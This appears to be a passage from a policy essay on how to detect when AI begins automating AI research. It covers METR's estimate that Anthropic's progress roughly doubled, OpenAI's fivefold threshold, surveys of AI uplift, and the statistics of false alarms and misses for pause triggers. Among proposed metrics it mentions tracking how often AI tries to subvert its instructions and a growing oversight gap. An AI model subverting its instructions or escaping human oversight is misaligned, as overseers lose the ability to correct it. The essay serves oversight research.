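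It makes sense for a warning to include expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders can't check the company's expectations. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models are among the evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish, and the prospectus does not specify which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

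Development continued after the threshold was met, and Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications. At this threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' goals, and records of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

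### Did the tests fail?

The tasks seem to have worked as rule-out tests. While models were failing them, Anthropic had an easily obtained and fairly solid reason to believe that AI could not automate its research, and there is no sign that it ever mistakenly cleared a model that had crossed the threshold based on these tasks. Once models began to pass, Anthropic openly reported that the tasks no longer provided this reassurance.

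The policy gave no good guidance on what should happen next. Under Karnofsky's rule, developers should treat a model that passes the hardest practical test as if it had crossed the tripwire. Anthropic's tasks were easier than that, but the table of results shows roughly when such a rule would have taken effect. If the rule had used the eight-hour kernel marker, Opus 4.5 would have passed in November 2025, a year before Anthropic said the threshold had been met. If it had required all three 40-hour markers, even Mythos Preview would have fallen short because of the compiler task.

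The suite was a poor guide to when the threshold had arrived, but it might have been a reasonable signal to start preparing. A year's notice would be a false alarm if the aim was to stop just before the threshold, but it would have been very useful for preparation, even though it is only about half the time that Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need.

Anthropic replaced the tests with surveys, examples and the judgement of one officer. This evidence covers parts of research that the tests left out, such as taste and the ability to manage a long project, and a company may sensibly rely on it when deciding about its own models. It would be much harder to use in an agreement between competitors, because a rival can't repeat an officer's conversations with staff the way it can rerun a kernel task. The rival would also have little reason to halt its own work just because Anthropic's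 employees had changed their minds.

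## Would measuring the speed of AI research work better?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two parts, and one of them is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which doesn't depend on test scores. A government could tie a pause to the same criterion. Such a trigger would measure the acceleration itself, so nobody would have to guess how well a test score carries over to real research.

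The drawback of measuring research speed is that the warning would come late. Economists distinguish leading indicators, which change before the event of interest, from lagging indicators, which change after it. For house-building, permits are a leading indicator and completed houses are a lagging one. A model's score on research tasks can be a leading indicator of faster research, while faster improvement in finished models is a lagging indicator because it appears only after research has sped up.

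### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure this speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data included scores for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

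METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, METR's fit to the scores shows that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

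The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, part of its rapid rise since then was catching up, and 1.4 may be closer to the truth. But if the rivals tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high, and their later progress would look slower than it was.

METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times while investigating. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The researchers it interviewed described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

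Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for METR's own staff.

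### Twice as fast as what?

Measuring speed requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result more than any error in the data. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A trigger set at twice the 2022–2024 pace would nearly have gone off, and it would have been a false alarm because AI was not yet doing much AI research.

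METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls in the faster period. If Anthropic's earlier models followed the same trend as Epoch AI's index, they gained about 8 points a year before then, and the recent 29 points a year is more than three and a half times that rate. Two governments using different baselines could therefore disagree about whether the same scores show the rate of progress doubling or nearly quadrupling.

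The result also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of about 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. A government that relied on public releases would have had weaker evidence of acceleration, and had it later.

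Even with perfect access, a change in the rate of progress takes time to detect. At 29 points a year instead of 15, models gain an extra 1.2 points a month. The uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index can be about 3.5 points either way, so the extra gain would take three months to match it. METR had a year of faster progress to analyze, and its interval for the speedup still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. In that year, Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

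Saturation affects the index too. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to their ceilings, so progress may seem to slow when it hasn't.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company can improve its models faster because AI helps its researchers, because it has bought more chips or hired more people, or because somebody has found an unusually productive idea. Only the first is a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. To tell these causes apart, someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

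METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Part of its reasoning is public. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025. The reasons for attributing most of today's acceleration to AI are among the redactions, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

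Cotra offers a partial check by calculating how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to double:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on "compute multipliers", the better algorithms and designs that get more out of each chip. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to supply all of the extra progress. They must therefore improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
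2. Researchers need computing power for experiments to find these multipliers. If labour and experiments matter equally, the increase in labour must be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. After several months, the figure might be about 10.

If training compute supplied a third of the earlier progress and keeps contributing at the same rate, the multipliers have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total rate of progress to double. If compute supplied half, they have to improve three times as fast.

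Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to Cotra's 10. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are uncertain. In April, Anthropic calculated that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40. By that standard, an uplift of 12 would fall well short.

### The chips behind the experiments

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* stressed that AI workers need chips. Tadepalli, who wrote it, makes a related objection to METR's 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out training compute but not R&D compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce far more ideas, a sensible company will also give them far more computing power for experiments.

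Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to R&D compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

The split also changes how much AI must be helping researchers. For software to progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra R&D compute, researchers would have to become 5.3 times as productive. If the company increased R&D compute by the same factor as productivity, they would only have to become 2.5 times as productive.

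Tadepalli assumes that each additional unit of computing power costs the same, although a company may have to pay more for scarce chips or take them away from paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports his calculation that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute. That is a steep rise, but chips were in very short supply in 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its R&D compute grew, and the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

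Even with the numbers, people could disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic may have bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, in which case AI is in some sense responsible for all of it. The total acceleration matters most to a government worried that progress is too fast to oversee. The split between AI and chips matters more if the government is worried about a runaway loop, since AI can improve its own code in days but a company may wait months for chips.

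The table shows how much AI alone speeds up progress under the two estimates of its share. AI's effect is the overall factor raised to the power of that share, so multiplying it by the effect of everything else gives the overall factor.

| Overall pace | AI's part, at an 80% share | AI's part, at a 44% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
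| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |

### Has progress doubled by Anthropic's own definition?

According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 compares how fast overall capabilities are progressing with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D. AI need only be a plausible cause of the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Later that week, on 6 November, Cotra wrote that METR's findings seemed to show that Anthropic had already met it.

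For that to be right, METR's result for well-specified tasks would have to hold for "overall" capabilities, which is doubtful because AI has generally improved faster on work that a computer can check. The pace would also have to be at least twice the old rate, and METR's slopes give 1.9 times. Under the policy, the whole doubling can count if AI is plausibly the main cause. A stricter threshold that required AI alone to double progress would need an overall pace of about 2.4 times the old rate if AI were responsible for 80% of the acceleration, and 4.8 times if AI were responsible for 44%.

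The policy also does not specify how sure anyone has to be that a doubling has occurred. Suppose the interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the central estimate, as METR's does. A cautious rule that triggers a pause as soon as the interval includes 2 would take effect at a central estimate of about 1.4. A rule that requires the whole interval to be above 2 would take effect at about 2.5. The choice of rule could therefore shift a pause by many months, so an agreement between governments would have to settle it in advance.

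### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is much higher. A model reaches the company's strictest level, Critical, if it either is a superhuman research agent (the leading indicator) or brings about a generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months (the lagging indicator).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model at the lower level, High. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Fortune (2026) describes this as a pledge to pause development until the company has worked out better controls.

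In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical in any category (cybersecurity). OpenAI released that model the same month with stronger safeguards. So even if OpenAI's models reached Critical for self-improvement, the resulting pause might be short.

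If "several months" means six, a fivefold pace would already have produced 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the lagging indicator is met. If it means three, the total would be 15 months of progress, and if it means nine, 45 months.

The pace would also have to reach five times its 2024 level first. Suppose that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was progressing at twice its 2024 pace in October 2026, and that the pace doubles every year. It would reach five times the 2024 pace in February 2028, and the trigger would fire that August. Between October 2026 and August 2028, OpenAI would have made as much progress as it would in about seven years at its 2024 pace.

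The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes the two-month time horizon as a replacement and argues that OpenAI's threshold can't be measured anyway. OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement or explain how to tell whether the step between two releases is as large as an earlier one. A developer can release the same improvement as one large update or three small ones, so counting releases would show a threefold difference in pace even if the models ended up equally capable.

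More technical measures have wide margins of error too. By one estimate from Epoch AI, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The longest time in that range is about three times the shortest, so a fivefold acceleration would be harder to detect than it seems. A superhuman research agent might be easier to recognise, but OpenAI names no test for one. By the time a model does research better than the best people, it has probably also been speeding up research for some time.

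The post also objects that OpenAI itself would make the judgment. Outside evaluators contributed to the GPT-5.5 system card in every risk category the framework tracks except self-improvement. Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar ones.

An acceleration to five times the 2024 pace would probably be obvious despite the problems with measurement, so a threshold that high would make OpenAI less likely to halt work over a false alarm. But it would also leave very little time to act.

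OpenAI has since suggested a measure that companies could share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company will publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. It varies continuously and doesn't require experts to write and grade tasks, so it may stay useful longer than most benchmarks. But it is a poor guide to the skills that models learn through reinforcement learning, which account for much of the recent progress. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

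### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are a much cheaper way to estimate AI's effect, and a company can repeat them every month. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The workers' median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

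Both answers can be true. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours of a day on work that AI doesn't help with, and one hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken 17 hours by hand. The same output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the chart is worth no more than an hour of ordinary work, the day is no more valuable than before. For a trigger, value is the better measure because it is closer to a researcher's contribution to progress.

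Even the estimates of value are probably too high. Developers in METR's early 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only one of the seven clearly had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even that was better described as an increase in speed than in value.

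Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not representative. But the answers were fairly similar, and repeating the same questions should reveal a trend even if everyone exaggerates, as long as they do so by about the same amount each time. Looking back, respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027.

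If the 12-fold uplift at Anthropic actually measures speed, and the ratio between speed and value is the same there, value would increase by about 6 to 8 times. That is within Cotra's range for the help needed at the start of a doubling, but below the 10 times she thinks is needed now. METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be better placed to judge than the people doing the work.

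A controlled experiment would not rely on anyone's opinion, but many people now refuse to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) therefore compares two models. METR randomly assigned participants Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models were released about four months apart.

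In principle, METR could repeat this with each new model and multiply the results to track uplift over several years. But the errors would multiply too. The pilot also used a single task with quick, clear feedback, and AI tends to do unusually well on such tasks. If research as a whole had sped up 1.8 times in four months, METR would probably have found much more than a doubling at Anthropic.

### Watching who does the work

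Another approach is to look for changes in how a company operates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Several would track how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it distributes its computing power, and what share of its R&D spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. If AI is replacing human labour, the capital share should rise.

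Each of these metrics can change for other reasons. The capital share also rises when chips become more expensive or experiments get larger, and headcount falls when a company runs short of money. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading them together.

Other metrics concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They would track how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, how often AI tries to subvert its instructions, and how many errors people find when they review earlier work. It would be particularly worrying if a company gave AI more of the important decisions while finding more defects in the AI's output, and no measure of speed would reveal this.

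Anthropic already publishes a measure of this general kind. Globaia explains that Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of the work AI did in each, on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At the level called "AI leads", Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result.

| 2026 | March | April | May | June | July | August |
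|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI leads | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

This share may give earlier warning than benchmark slopes, since a company hands work over before the resulting models are finished. It is still hard to forecast because the 50% date depends on the assumed growth pattern. If the share keeps rising by five points a month, that date is January 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve fitted to the first and last months, the date is October 2026.

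The ratings come largely from Claude, so Anthropic compared them with its employees' ratings. Claude and the employees chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. When two employees rated the same task, they chose the same level only 35% of the time, which suggests that the categories are vague and that an outside inspector might get different results.

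None of the work was fully automated in August, although METR later estimated that progress had about doubled over the preceding year. Research therefore sped up well before full automation, and a trigger set to fire only when AI did most research without people would have missed it. A company could also automate nearly all of its research while its models kept improving at the same rate, if new discoveries became harder to find as fast as AI got better at finding them. A trigger based on speed would then never fire, even though hardly anyone understood how the company was building its models.

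### A sceptical reading

METR's figures do not show that AI has entered a runaway loop, in which each improvement speeds up the next. Anthropic may have benefited from a single, unusually large training run, which would look like faster progress for a while before the pace fell back. Globaia cites three commentators who estimate that, in this case, the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times. Alternatively, AI may have doubled the pace of progress once, and the pace will now stay at that level.

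These readings fit the scores so far about equally well, but they imply very different amounts of progress in 2027. According to a model from the AI Futures Project, the first implies 1.2 to 1.5 years' worth, the second two years' worth, and the third four or five. On Anthropic's index, those are gains of roughly 20, 30, and 60 to 75 points. It should be fairly clear by the middle of 2027 whether there is a strong loop, but by then such a loop would have been running for months.

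In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down. Writing in September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment six weeks later is evidence against the view that nothing had sped up, but it does not refute his argument about future progress.

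Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is now considerably more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then explode. He argues that a doubling without serious trouble from limited computing power rules out the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. He also thinks part of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

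If AI's help does not explain the acceleration, something else must have made each unit of research effort more productive, and that would also strengthen the loop once AI supplied the effort. Sceptics can avoid this conclusion by arguing that extra compute explains the acceleration, or that the acceleration is not real. METR's lower estimates of 1.1 to 1.4 leave room for the second argument.

### Who would see the evidence?

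METR's assessment took about six person-months of work, much less than building and timing month-long test tasks takes. An inspectorate could afford to do the same at every frontier company several times a year, though access would be a bigger obstacle than money.

METR was at Anthropic by invitation, and it acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. An inspectorate would need a legal right of entry and stricter rules about where its staff may work afterwards.

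Companies would also have to show someone the evidence without revealing it to their rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals could hide one company accelerating much faster than the others, so the inspectors would still need the individual figures. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

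Measuring the speed of AI research could work within one country. It would be harder between the United States and China, because data proving how fast a company is improving its models may also show a competitor how to do it, while a benchmark score reveals far less.

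## What can be said for a single threshold, and do combined triggers do better?

Rivals can share benchmark scores more safely than research records, which is one reason to base a pause trigger on a single fixed number.

### The case for one fixed number

One argument for a single numerical threshold is that outsiders can check it. In autumn 2024, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, with an average of 1.56. They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54). They disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies set thresholds alone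 (−1.43).

A numerical threshold is also hard to reinterpret under commercial pressure. Dickens points out that a company deciding whether to pause must weigh a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and he doesn't expect anyone to judge the risk rationally in that position. A company that has committed to a number can still break its promise, but everyone will know. Once Anthropic relied on overall judgement instead, there was room to argue about each new model.

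A single threshold makes corruption easier to catch than risk assessments do, because a company has either exceeded the threshold or not. The AI Futures Project warns in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that companies would pressure anyone who assesses their risks, and that a government could use such assessments to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

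A rough line may do better than careful judgement, because judgement takes time. Many countries forbid driving above a fixed blood alcohol level. Some drivers are dangerous below the limit and others would be safe above it, but police can measure a driver's alcohol level at the roadside, and the limit applies however sober the driver feels. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A line set 30% too high would take effect six weeks late, whereas the horizon would grow by 78% during three months of argument about whether a model was dangerous.

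However, AI companies can train models on whatever a trigger measures, while drivers can't train themselves to pass a breath test when drunk. The experts in the survey broadly agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One AI researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of runaway progress. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but nearly all favoured more transparency.

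The surveyed experts also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues took to mean frequently updated. Updates would help with saturation, but companies would lobby over each one. The experts cared much less about whether thresholds were quantitative (0.62).

The fixed number could be a model's age instead of a test score. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that companies should do AI R&D only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to work out which uses of AI count as AI R&D, but they could check a model's age much more easily than its abilities, and the rule would never saturate. It would also have more effect when progress was fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be further behind the newest one. But it would be a permanent speed limit and wouldn't show when the automation threshold was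 near.

### How low should the line be?

A trigger can halt development while AI is still far from automating research (a false alarm) or let development continue when AI is close to doing so (a miss). Lowering the score that triggers a pause makes misses rarer and false alarms more common.

The best place for the line depends on what each error costs. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a miss M, and the chance that AI is near the threshold q. Continuing has an expected cost of q × M, and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Pausing is therefore the better choice whenever

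q > F / (F + M).

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to pause once the chance of danger exceeds 25%, and that threshold drops to about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad.

A test score helps by changing q. Suppose that models far from the threshold score 50 on average and models near it score 70, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. This spread reflects luck, poor scaffolds and differences in how well test skills carry over to research. If the two cases seemed equally likely before the test, the best cut-off is 60 + 11.25 × ln(F / M), where 60 is halfway between the averages and 11.25 is the variance (15²) divided by the gap between the averages (20).

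| Relative cost of errors | Best cut-off | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm 3 times as costly | 72 | 7% | 56% |
| Equally costly | 60 | 25% | 25% |
| Miss 3 times as costly | 48 | 56% | 7% |
| Miss 10 times as costly | 34 | 86% | 1% |

With this test, someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose a trigger that 86% of harmless models would set off, which is close to pausing whatever the score. Someone who thinks a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss should accept missing more than half of the dangerous models. These two people could choose such different triggers even if they agreed completely about what the test measures and how accurate it is.

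A more precise test would bring the best cut-offs much closer together. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 15, and a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off would be 57, with 8% false alarms and fewer than 1% misses. Prior beliefs matter as much as how bad a miss is. With the original test and the same ten-to-one weighting, the best cut-off would be 59 instead of 34 if danger seemed only 10% likely beforehand.

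Nobody has reliable figures for F and M, but we know some of what determines them. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted AI development alone, China would take about a year to catch up. A six-month pause triggered by a false alarm would use up about half of that time, leaving less for a later pause. A milder response would make false alarms less harmful, which is one argument for a gradual slowdown, such as the adjustable tax on research computing proposed in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*. The harm from a miss depends mainly on how fast AI would improve after automating research, and people disagree about that.

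### Three tests instead of one

Moving the cut-off on a single test reduces false alarms only by increasing misses, or vice versa. Combining several tests can reduce both. Suppose there are three tests, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of a miss, and that their errors are independent. If any one test is enough to trigger a pause, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the chance of a miss is 0.3³, or 3%.

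| Rule | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 49% | 3% |
| Two of three | 10% | 22% |
| All three | 1% | 66% |

Requiring two of three tests produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on a single test. But if AI is equally likely to be near the threshold or far from it, pausing when any one of the three is triggered is better once a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If the chance that AI is near is 10%, a miss has to be about 18 times as bad.

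These figures are for a single reading, but companies release new models repeatedly. With six releases a year and independent errors each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when AI was never near the threshold would be 98% for the any-one rule, 48% for the two-of-three rule and 5% for the all-three rule. Misses become less serious with repetition, because a danger missed in one model may be detected in the next. The two-of-three rule would miss it twice in a row only 5% of the time. But a delay of one release could still matter a great deal if progress was very fast.

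This assumes that the tests give wrong results for different reasons. If all three use quick automatic scoring, a model that is good at short, checkable tasks may pass them all without being able to run a research project. The same tests may also miss a model that speeds up research mainly through better judgement about experiments.

Suppose that half of each test's errors come from such a shared cause, while each test remains as accurate as before. The any-one rule then misses 15% of dangerous models instead of 3%, and the all-three rule gives false alarms 10% of the time instead of 1%. The two-of-three rule hardly changes, with 13% false alarms and 22% misses. If all the errors were shared, three tests would be no better than one.

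Much of the public evidence on AI progress comes from the same source. Costa collected 71 quantitative results on AI capabilities and their effects and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon measurements. By a standard measure of concentration, the collection was equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. An error in METR's tasks or scoring would therefore affect most of these results at once. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made much of his audit possible.

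A panel of three triggers would be more useful if it combined different kinds of evidence, for example an automatically scored engineering test, expert reviews of complete research projects, and records of how a company divides work between people and AI. A measure of the pace of progress may be less independent than it seems, since METR's estimate for Anthropic relied largely on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks.

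### What the proposed designs would fix

Most experts in Schuett and colleagues' Oxford survey wanted several thresholds for different purposes. They distinguished capability thresholds, which depend on the safeguards around a model, from red lines, which rule out a capability regardless of safeguards.

| Statement | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
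| Red lines should determine when to pause development | 0.93 |
| Computing-power thresholds should pick out models for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should determine when to pause development | 0.50 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

The experts disagreed more about using capability thresholds for a pause than about almost anything else in the survey. Support for pausing rose to 0.83 when the question was about a company that had exceeded a threshold and could not put adequate safeguards in place. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have suggested that thresholds were.

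Separate thresholds for separate abilities would help with unevenness, because a sharp rise in coding ability could trigger one even if the model's average score stayed low. A series of thresholds with increasingly strict responses would also make errors less harmful. If the lowest threshold only requires a company to notify a regulator, many false alarms are acceptable, and it doesn't matter if the test behind it later saturates. The highest threshold, which triggers a pause, would still need a test that had not saturated. Separate thresholds would not reduce the problem of weak transfer if they all relied on the same kind of test.

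Costa would go further and replace the single score with a portfolio of 16 kinds of measurement, including computing resources, reliability, long projects, human preferences and field experiments. He opposes averaging them into one number because each measures something different. The portfolio could reveal an uneven profile, and the field experiments would show whether skills shown on tests carry over to real work. To help with saturation, he recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of openly available models, so that researchers can tell when a new version of a test has changed the scale.

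But a portfolio still needs a rule for when to stop. Four measures might rise while three stay flat, and somebody would have to decide whether that was enough to stop. The 14 metrics of automation that Chan and colleagues proposed leave the same question open. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish many figures on how they use AI in research, but that neither has named values at which it would limit its work.

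Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) does give a rule. Forethought, a research organisation, considers AI very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. Software progress means better algorithms, data and tools, leaving aside extra chips. A company would pause, unless it already had strong protective measures, if it saw either of two warning signs:

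- It has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, and AI is a plausible cause.
- A model passes a deliberately easy test, for example by completing five of ten AI R&D tasks on its own. The tasks must be easy enough that a model that fails the test is very unlikely to be able to triple the pace of progress.

The easy test is a backup in case progress speeds up too suddenly for the other sign to give warning. Pausing on either sign makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely, so Forethought tries to make false alarms less disruptive. A company that doubts an alarm would pause, let a few employees use the model, and run a randomised trial and a survey to find out how much it helped them. If it decided to resume, it would reconsider that decision every month for six months and write a new test.

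Measuring actual progress at least partly deals with weak transfer, and replacing the test whenever models get close to passing it deals with saturation. Unevenness remains a problem, because a score of five tasks out of ten doesn't show which five a model can do.

The speed measurement may also be too slow. If the pace of progress doubles every year, then by the time a company has made three years' worth of progress in 18 months, its current pace is 3.2 times the old one, which is already past Forethought's danger line. If AI is very likely to be the cause, Forethought accepts a shorter test of one year's worth of progress in six months. With the pace doubling every year, a company would meet this test at 2.4 times the old pace, about four months before the danger line. The shorter test may already have been met, since METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled,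 although METR measured overall improvement on well-specified tasks and used a later baseline.

### Letting an independent body decide

The experts in the survey thought accredited third parties should verify whether a model had exceeded a threshold (1.28), and preferred them to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). The third party could simply check a number, as in the two-month time-horizon proposal, or make the whole judgement.

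The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal system would be a group of outside assessors with the same access as employees. They would estimate the risk that each company's work posed over the coming months, and the government would set a maximum. The assessors could take account of uneven abilities and weak transfer, and ignore any test that had saturated. The project's illustrative limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, which would add up to about 42% for three companies over 18 months. But the estimates would be very rough, and no assessor could reliably tell 1% a month from 2%.

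An independent body can also examine people instead of models. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors based at a company choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The staff have to show that they thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but they don't have to explain things about neural networks that nobody understands. If they fail, the company stops the work and any release that depends on it until they can explain it. Repeated failures would lead to a wider halt.

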